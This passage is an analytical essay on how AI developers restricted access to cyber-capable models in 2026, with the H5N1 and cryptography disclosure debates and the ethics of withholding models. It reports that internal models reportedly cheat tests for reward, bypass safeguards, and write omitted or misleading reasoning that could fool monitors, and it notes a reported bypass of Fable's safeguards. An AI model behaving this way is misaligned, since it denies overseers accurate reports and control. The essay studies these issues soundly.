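Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let it prove later which documents it had at the time. The hashes cannot show that those documents describe real flaws. However, human contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89 percent of them.

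Independent tests support the main claim but not everything it implied. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the Institute also found that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended networks.

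Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations reported 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but many of them had also begun spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

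Defenders mainly need to find flaws, whereas attackers also have to exploit them. If public models could already find many flaws, the defenders whom Anthropic left out lost less than it seemed, and attackers lacked access to the skill in which Anthropic's model was most clearly ahead, exploiting flaws. This makes the restriction easier to justify, but it also means that Anthropic's partners got less of a head start than the number of flaws they found suggests. A working exploit does help defenders somewhat, because it proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false alarms.

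### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests of Mythos Preview, says the company decided against general release largely because of the model's cybersecurity skills. A footnote adds that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, the model's own misbehaviour and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

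Anthropic's safety framework would therefore have let it sell the model to anyone. The company deserves credit for holding back, but a voluntary decision gives the public less assurance than a rule, because the company could have reversed it without breaking a commitment.

Anthropic gave partners access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Its terms limited partners to using the model for cybersecurity work.

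Anthropic used classifiers to monitor partners' use of the model for activities ranging from routine flaw-finding to writing computer worms, but not to block anything, so that defenders could work freely. In public models with similar abilities, it planned to block worm-writing and, in many or most cases, exploit development.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had rated them, so about three in eight of those checked were false alarms or less serious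 than rated.

On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, working in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

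### Fable for the public, Mythos by application

Anthropic said from the start that it would release models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) said that the company had not yet developed such safeguards and that, to its knowledge, neither had any other developer. A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

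The two statements are not quite contradictory. On 2 June Anthropic described safeguards that would be strong and also precise enough to separate a defender's request from an attacker's. Fable's safeguards are strong but imprecise. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they prevented the model from making any progress on the company's tests of offensive cyber tasks, but they also catch some legitimate security work. Anthropic met its condition for the model as a whole by leaving the dual-use capability out of the public version.

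Project Glasswing's members could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards, so defenders kept their early access for security work after it had ended for all other uses.

Three days after the launch, the US government's order interrupted access to both models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. This is one side's account, and Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June, after two weeks of work with the company.

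Anthropic has since widened access to Mythos in stages. On 21 August it began using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's code and suggests patches. On 6 October it opened a verification programme that security teams can apply to join. The programme has three levels of access, and Anthropic said it would move Glasswing's members into one of them. The programme now covers *Claude Mythos 5.2*, released in November, which costs about a third of what Anthropic charged partners for Mythos Preview after their credits ran out.

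### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI has reached a similar arrangement by asking security workers to prove who they were, rather than starting with a list of invited partners. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which it published in May 2026, shows what approval changed. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, but it wrote one for a vetted user who wanted to test a repair. It refused again when that user asked it to run the exploit against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, would do that.

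OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable. Gated access of this kind may therefore give defenders much the same model as the public has, with fewer restrictions.

The programme is now called Daybreak. As of late November, OpenAI offered these levels:

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | General models with ordinary safeguards |
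| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as studying malware and checking patches |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | A model trained to find flaws, prove that attackers could exploit them and develop fixes |

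Users must own the systems they test or have explicit permission to test them. Some safeguards remain after approval. In May, for example, OpenAI still blocked vetted users from using GPT-5.5 to steal credentials or deploy malware. Individuals must also protect their accounts with phishing-resistant methods, since anyone who stole an account would have the same privileges.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes OpenAI's list of controls, which includes monitoring and legal attestations. OpenAI is less specific about what it records than Anthropic, which has a 30-day retention rule. Approval does not include zero data retention, which is a separate arrangement under which OpenAI would not store a customer's requests. Organisations with zero data retention must set up another form of safety processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

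OpenAI cites the same reason as Anthropic for giving defenders access first. When it expanded Daybreak in August, it said it wanted trusted defenders to have frontier models "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the announcement came days after OpenAI had delayed its Astra model, which had reached what the company considered critical hacking ability in safety tests.

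Both companies signed an open letter that month with more than 100 other technology and financial organisations, including Google and Microsoft. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, the signatories predicted more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the coming months. They wrote that organisations could "use the defenders' window to make our digital world much more secure" if they acted decisively. They asked leading AI companies to give access, money and training to those who defend critical infrastructure, and asked everyone to fix existing weaknesses in their own software.

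### Choosing the defenders

A developer that gives defenders access first has to decide who counts as a defender. For its June expansion, Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, their intended use, the risk, and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval.

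It makes sense to favour organisations that many people depend on, because repairs to shared software protect people who never had the model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge a certificate to make a fake bank website look genuine. The repair protects a village shop as well as a bank, provided the shop's devices receive the update.

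Keeping the group small also reduces the risk that an attacker gains access. If each partner has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the yearly chance that at least one does so is about 5 percent with 50 partners and about 18 percent with 200. A developer can close a misused account, but perhaps not before the attacker has found something valuable. Each new partner should therefore protect enough people to justify the added risk.

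An organisation that many people depend on does not necessarily need early access the most. Google and Microsoft have their own models and large security teams. The same access might make more difference to two volunteers who maintain a widely used library, but they are less likely to have a department that can satisfy a security review.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security vendors have a particular reason to want it, because a competitor with access could build products on the model that they cannot. By choosing who gets access, the developer helps decide which vendors succeed, even if it doesn't intend to. Axios also points out that selective access lets AI companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

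Anthropic can reply that it also helped small maintainers. It let them apply for access, scanned their projects and paid security firms to check the results before reporting them. In August it added $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. This is a good answer to the complaint that large companies took all the benefit, but the maintainers were mainly short of time. Several asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Credits for an AI model will save them time only if the model can do some of the checking and repair.

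Vendors without early access have a stronger complaint, since a company that loses customers during the window does not get them back when it closes. OpenAI now lets approved partners build its security models into products for their own clients, and Anthropic is working with partners to do the same. That protects more customers but does not help vendors that were not approved. Published criteria and a right to apply would have reduced the unfairness more, but both came months after Project Glasswing began.

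Independent researchers are also at a disadvantage under OpenAI's system. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, but reduced refusals on the newest models require Daybreak Red, which individuals normally cannot get. They will tend to work with older tools than the companies whose products they examine.

Foreign defenders have even less assurance. All the named launch partners were American, and Anthropic presented the project partly as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Even with partners in more than 15 countries, the project leaves out most of the world. People elsewhere benefit when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, but nobody is looking for flaws in the software that only their tax office or power company uses. The suspension in June also showed that a foreign hospital could pass Anthropic's vetting and still lose access because of a decision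 in Washington.

A government might object to giving a hostile state's defenders early access because it cannot tell them from the state's attackers, who may work in the same building. This justifies excluding some countries' security agencies, but it is a poor reason to exclude a water company in a country that is neither an ally nor hostile. A developer could treat such a company more fairly by scanning its code and sending it the fixes, without giving it the model.

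### Caution, marketing and the competition

Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also good advertising. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, leaves open whether Anthropic's approach was "extreme caution or ingenious marketing". It could be both, since a company can profit from a true warning. The way to test the warning is to examine the model's capability, not the company's motives.

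Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, and that no disaster followed its release in late April. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. On Epoch AI's combined measure, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence either way, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and only a few weeks had passed.

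Anthropic's wording gave the sceptics some grounds for criticism. The phrase "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" suggested a sudden leap in finding flaws, which Epoch AI could not confirm. Carlini and colleagues were more careful, telling defenders without access that public models could probably find many hundreds of flaws in their code.

The argument for giving defenders access first assumes that rivals will catch up, which answers another objection, that a few months' delay is pointless when rivals are so close. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, and OpenAI was holding back Astra by August. If rivals never caught up, Anthropic could keep the model to itself and nobody would need a head start. But the developer can't control when rivals catch up and the head start ends, so the delay is useful only to the extent that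 defenders make repairs during it.

OpenAI, the first rival to catch up, adopted much the same policy and limited its most permissive cybersecurity models to vetted users, so its catching up did not end the defenders' head start.

### An emergency, or a sensible precaution?

Anthropic had never promised to sell Mythos Preview, so it did not need to claim necessity to withhold the model from the public. Withholding it for two months denied the public a better programming and research assistant, but it also kept criminals from using a model that was good at writing exploits. That is a strong public-interest argument, even if the model's lead was at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

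Giving the model to partners needs a better justification. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, and later about 200, access to a model that would write attack code on request, without any of the blocking it considered essential for the public. If Anthropic normally rules out such access, it should be able to show that the partners' need was an emergency.

The peril was grave because software that runs hospitals and power grids contained serious flaws that a new kind of model could find cheaply. Anthropic forecast that it was 6 to 12 months away, which is fairly near but leaves time to try other measures first. Most of the evidence was secret, but the UK institute's tests independently supported it within weeks.

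It was less certain that early access would avert the danger. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported, although most were still within the usual 90-day repair period. Early access also created a risk that somebody at a partner organisation would misuse the model. With vetting, monitoring and the power to close accounts, that risk was probably small compared with the danger to the partners' users.

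Anthropic helped create the danger by building the model. It argues, in effect, that others would soon have built a similar one anyway. Even if that is true, Anthropic may still owe something to the people it put at risk. Its credits and donations are a reasonable start, though most of that support is free use of its own products.

### Whether partners needed the model itself

The hardest condition for Anthropic to meet is that no less harmful means would do. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company's announcement accompanying the August changes, describes a less harmful means. According to the announcement, the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can access a model directly and steer it, and the risk is much lower when the user receives only a specific result, such as a patch or a security alert. A Claude Security customer, for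 example, gets a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

Claude Security was available in early May, running on a weaker model than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had connected it to Mythos Preview then, many companies could have had their code scanned three months earlier, and partners that only wanted to find flaws would not have needed direct access to the model. This would have been safer and fairer than giving direct access to a chosen few.

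Anthropic has several possible arguments in its defence. Some partners wanted to test their networks by simulating an attack, and they could not do that with a list of patches. The company was still developing the safeguards that keep the model within its task. Results can also be dangerous. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that customers own, but anyone can copy an open-source program and submit it. An attacker who did so would receive a list of flaws to exploit, though not the exploits themselves.

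These are good reasons for giving direct access in some cases and for caution in opening the scanner to everybody. They do not explain why a vetted hospital group that wanted its code checked had to wait until August. Anthropic was already scanning open-source projects and reporting the flaws, so it knew how to provide results without giving access. Doing the same for hundreds of companies would have required many more people to check the reports. But the Danube judges did not accept cost as an excuse, and a company offering $100 million in credits could have spent part of it on reviewers.

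The necessity argument mostly succeeds for the partners that had to test exploits on their own systems. Other partners only needed someone to find the flaws in their systems, so direct access was a convenience that Anthropic would have to defend by its benefits.

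## The argument for keeping models and findings back

A developer that releases results instead of access to its model still has to decide which results are safe to release. Patches usually are, but a way to break a widely used cipher, or a list of mutations that would help a deadly virus spread, may not be, because anyone who reads it can use it and the developer can't take it back. People who would withhold such findings, and sometimes the models that produce them, argue that the possible harm is too large to rely on a guess about who will use the knowledge first.

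### The H5N1 papers

Biologists faced this choice in 2011, when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever spread between people. The papers identified mutations that might make it spread between them more easily.

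The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both manuscripts. In December 2011 it asked the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board feared an unusually severe pandemic. It thought most readers needed to know only that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which they could still learn from the redacted papers. The board had no power to enforce its request, but the journals delayed publication. In January leading flu researchers suspended experiments of this kind for 60 days, but the suspension lasted about a year.

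Redaction proved hard to carry out. Health officials who tracked bird flu wanted the list of mutations so they could check samples from poultry and patients for them. Somebody would have had to decide which of the world's laboratories could see the missing details, and keep them from leaking the information. US officials had not found a workable way to do this by the time the board met again. In February a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu researchers and health officials, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

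At the end of March the board reversed its advice. After reading revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It judged that the papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and that international cooperation against flu depended on sharing information freely. Fouchier's revision also clarified that the ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that outcome. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

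The board changed its mind mainly because it learned more about these two papers, so its reversal does not show that redaction is wrong in general. The lack of any known attack since then also does not show that publication was safe, because few people could have repeated the work and an attempt might have failed unnoticed. The episode is better evidence that whoever withholds details from the public must have a way to pass them on to defenders who need them.

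### The encryption findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI had to make a similar decision about cryptography. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical operations that are easy to perform and, as far as most people know, impractical to reverse. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so repairing one program will not remove them. According to the statement, they do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and they pose no immediate threat to the public.

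The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

The developers told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA) referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it urged the operators of the most sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Officials had known for much longer that something like this was coming. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), a repost of an Axios article,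 says the government and the developers had been talking privately since the summer.

The companies looked for such weaknesses mainly because early discovery gives defenders time to act. They added that "American labs are not the only research labs", so others may find the same weaknesses. Both companies are bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

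They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to assess and fix them. But Goldwasser distinguishes this from slowing research, arguing that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries and that mathematical results do not stay within national borders or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has an interest in the subject, though the argument does not depend on it.

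Goldwasser's argument supports the companies' decision to test their models on cryptography. It offers limited support for secrecy, because withholding a discovery that adversaries can make themselves only gives defenders time to replace the weak algorithms.

The companies have restricted research as well as disclosure. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) cites reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some cryptography research at the NSA's request. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that on 8 December Anthropic barred all its customers, including vetted security teams, from using Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but conceded that they might block some work on designing new cryptography. Grubbs,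 an academic cryptographer, objects that engineers need the same tools to understand the weaknesses and build replacements. These measures slow discovery itself, so the companies can no longer rely on Goldwasser to defend everything they have done.

Anthropic withheld its findings about cryptographic algorithms that people rely on now, but on 30 November it published a theoretical attack on certain structured lattices, mathematical objects that underlie some of the new post-quantum standards. Goldwasser explains that this attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten any system in use. Publishing it helps researchers set safe parameters and gives criminals nothing to use. Anthropic was sensible to treat the two kinds of findings differently.

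### What outsiders could not judge

The strongest criticism of the December statement is that people were told to hurry but couldn't work out how much danger they were in. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets US civilian standards for cryptography, issued one short statement that named no algorithms. Academic cryptographers who knew the details were, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to secrecy, so everyone else had to guess.

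Their guesses differed. Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's wording in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Part of the evidence was that the NSA asked operators to list their uses of these curves but still allowed a larger curve and RSA, an older system, for some purposes. Hurst (2026) replied in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA, so the wording would have been the same with or without a new attack. Soghoian reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while a former NSA official called the matter a strategic priority and not a tactical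 emergency.

Even the word "broken" is ambiguous. Cryptographers call an algorithm broken when someone finds an attack substantially faster than the algorithm was supposed to allow, even if the attack is still impractical. The best publicly known attack on a good 256-bit curve takes roughly 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. A new method that needed only 2^100 steps would be 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still take about 40,000 years to finish. If the method needed 2^80 steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. The two cases call for very different responses, and an outsider has no way to tell them apart.

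Hurst argues that nobody has to settle the question to know what to do, because moving to post-quantum cryptography is right either way. This is a good answer for an organisation that can move everything quickly, but most have to decide what to move first. Suppose a company has 1,000 servers, 400 relying on elliptic curves and 600 on RSA, and can upgrade 100 a month. If it knows that only the curves are weak, it upgrades those 400 servers first, and they wait two months on average. If it doesn't know and upgrades in random order, they wait five months on average. Secrecy then raises the total exposure from 800 server-months to 2,000.

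Switching to post-quantum algorithms also carries risks. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. An organisation that does not know how weak its current algorithm is cannot compare that danger with the risk of adopting a less scrutinised one. Soghoian also warns that a panicked migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems out of service.

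In the router example, the researcher named the router and explained the workaround but kept back the attack code. Anthropic and OpenAI explained the workaround without naming the router. They could defend this by arguing that naming an algorithm is an attention hazard, because it shows every capable mathematician, and everyone with a strong model, where to look. That defence was reasonable while the name stayed secret. But Valsorda was already pointing to elliptic curves on 2 December, and Grubbs notes that by 7 December the New York Times had identified them as an area of concern. From then on, refusing to confirm the general type of algorithm protected little, although keeping the method secret could still protect a great deal.

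Anthropic and OpenAI warned people of the danger they had found, but a fuller warning might have done less harm. They could have asked independent cryptographers to examine the findings in confidence and then tell the public which systems to replace first and how soon. Soghoian recommends briefing cryptographers and letting them talk. Publishing these priorities would reveal something to attackers, but much less than publishing the method would.

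### The debate over unreleased models

A developer can publish a finding with the dangerous details removed, as the H5N1 board proposed, but cannot redact a model this way because nobody can list in advance everything it might be used to find. Developers who consider a model dangerous must therefore either rely on safeguards that block whole categories of requests or withhold the model.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report that employees of the two companies were debating in November 2026 whether some of their models could ever be released. The sources described internal models that were far more powerful than any on sale and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted to reserve future frontier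 models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

Mills describes two technical worries. The first is that developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. The second is that developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their reasoning or write a misleading version. If so, a monitor that reads this text may approve an action for reasons unrelated to why the model took it.

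Mills does not name the people who gave these accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect the models. But OpenAI had already halted one release over related concerns. The new model, due to launch in September, fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on accurately reporting what it had done. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, who said it was strange even to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

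The comparison with brakes works better for a known fault than for a model that has passed its tests, because engineers understand brakes well enough to know which tests matter. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to do better on a failed test may not remove the cause of the failure. A developer could therefore wait indefinitely for proof of safety, but if it requires only a passing result, it may release a model that has learned to pass the test and still has the underlying fault.

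Withholding a model does more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. Keeping the model away from criminals removes most of the danger that one will ask it for a virus. But a model that might act on its own against its developer's wishes would still be running inside the company, where the developer has the most to lose, even though it would be running in fewer places. Anthropic seems to accept this. Its spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins with training.

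### Anthropic's pause on general release

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to ensure that safety and security measures kept up with the pace of development. Customers keep the models already on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2, and the pause does not prevent Anthropic's own staff from using the models it holds back.

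Anthropic announced two further restraints on itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The other is the six-week delay in training its next model, mainly meant to give it time to secure model weights and improve its alignment work, which aims to make models act as their developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

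*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had explained the reasoning in September. Amodei had come to think that spending money on safety was not enough while capabilities improved so quickly, and that developers had to slow down for safety work to catch up. The argument depends on how fast safeguards improve compared with capabilities. If safeguards improve by 10 units a month and the capabilities they must contain grow by 15, the gap widens by 5 units a month, however good the safeguards are. Pausing capabilities for a month while safety work continues narrows the gap by 10 units, but it starts to widen again when the old pace resumes. A single pause therefore helps only if developers go more slowly afterwards or safety work speeds up.

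This reasoning implies that the pause should end when safety and security measures have caught up. That sets no end date, and it leaves Anthropic to judge when the measures are sufficient. The delay in training has a minimum length, and Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. In the November essay he went further, writing that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Such a promise can be hard to keep even if it is sincere, because the people who would have to reach that conclusion have spent years working on the opposite assumption. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

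The public-interest case for the pause is strong. The public keeps the current models but loses some weeks or months of a better one, and Anthropic gains time to find faults that it could not correct in a stolen copy. Anthropic had no duty to sell the models, just as it had none to sell Mythos Preview, so it does not need to plead necessity.

### The taxi and the bridge

The ethical case for withholding starts from the fact that a developer who takes risks with a powerful model is risking other people's lives. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates this with a story. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You refuse, as almost anyone would. For a passenger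 who expects to live another 40 years, a 1 percent chance of death shortens life by nearly five months on average.

Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to decide whether to release GPT-5 when Häggström wrote the paper in August 2025. Both hope to do something useful but risk a harm many times greater than the benefit. In Altman's case, Häggström has in mind an AI that takes control from humans and perhaps kills everyone.

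Häggström then sets out three differences between the cases. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger from a new model. The stakes are much larger for AI, with eight billion lives at risk and far more to gain than five minutes. The driver asks permission, but Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives may depend on the decision. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

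OpenAI released GPT-5 and no catastrophe followed. That is little evidence of whether the risk was acceptable, since a driver who tried a jump with a 1 in 100 chance of death would probably survive too. Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in 1945. Beforehand, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They reported that this was very unlikely but called for further work on the question. The test went ahead and ignition turned out to be impossible, but Häggström objects that those in charge did not know this when they decided.

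The difference in stakes points less clearly towards restraint than Häggström suggests. Saving five minutes is a trivial gain, and the story is less persuasive if the gain is large. Suppose one of the passengers is bleeding badly, and reaching hospital five minutes sooner would raise their chance of survival from 80 to 90 percent. The jump now saves 0.1 lives on average and loses 0.04, since four people each face a 1 percent risk of death, so the driver should probably jump. But the other passengers would still have good reason to complain if the driver did it without asking, so consent matters even when the gamble is a good one.

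Häggström does not argue for giving everyone a veto, because one objector could then stop any power station or vaccination campaign, and the technical progress that has made people richer would halt. But anything less than a veto leaves some people exposed to a risk they never accepted, so it cannot count as the kind of informed consent doctors ask for. Häggström instead proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but wrote that none of this existed in 2025.

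Elections are a better source of consent than a chief executive's judgement, but they cannot provide all the consent Häggström wants. A pandemic or an AI that escaped control would not stop at the borders of the country that voted to take the risk. An American majority cannot consent on behalf of people in Kenya, who would face the danger without having had a vote.

### Everyday risks and the cost of delay

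One reply to the argument from consent is that ordinary life involves imposing risks on strangers. Anyone who drives to work might kill a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need permission, and would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 1 in 10^30 chance of a fatal accident. So there must be some level above which a risk becomes unacceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this level a person's "Faust parameter" and sets his own at a 2 percent risk of human extinction, reasoning that AI might save humanity from other dangers.

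Two percent is very high for a single decision. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people already means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström is wary of relying on such calculations, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms leads to paradoxes, but he still thinks they deserve serious weight. He also warns against applying the limit to each release separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or slightly under half. The total risk would grow more slowly if the risks were connected, for example by all the models being safe or unsafe for the same reason, but a developer could not rely on that without evidence.

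Driving differs from releasing a dangerous model in more than the size of the risk. Most people who walk near traffic also benefit from it, as drivers, passengers or customers of shops that take deliveries. Drivers carry insurance, and legislatures set speed limits that voters can change. A farmer without internet access would gain little from a model that helped someone make a virus, and no insurer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. The comparison with everyday risks therefore refutes the claim that imposing any risk without consent is wrong, but it does not justify imposing a catastrophic risk.

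The more serious reply is that delay also kills people, and they do not consent to it either. Even in his September essay, which favours slowing down, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalled that his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Whether a pause saves lives overall depends on how bad the catastrophe it might prevent would be. Suppose AI will eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a six-week pause delays that benefit by six weeks. The pause then leads to about 1.15 million additional deaths. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the pause still saves lives overall if it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 1 in 7,000. If the catastrophe is a pandemic that would kill 30 million people, the pause has to reduce its chance by nearly 4 percentage points. To justify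 a pause, someone who worries only about pandemics therefore needs good evidence of a much larger effect than someone who worries about extinction does.

This calculation probably overstates the harm of withholding a model. Drug trials take years, so a six-week wait for a better model may not delay a cure by six weeks. A developer can also use the model for its own medical research, or give it to vetted hospitals and universities, while keeping it from the public. The harm of delay is therefore a much stronger objection to stopping development than to restricting access. A developer that also withheld a model from medical researchers would owe them an explanation of why vetting them was not enough.

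### Dangers of a model kept inside

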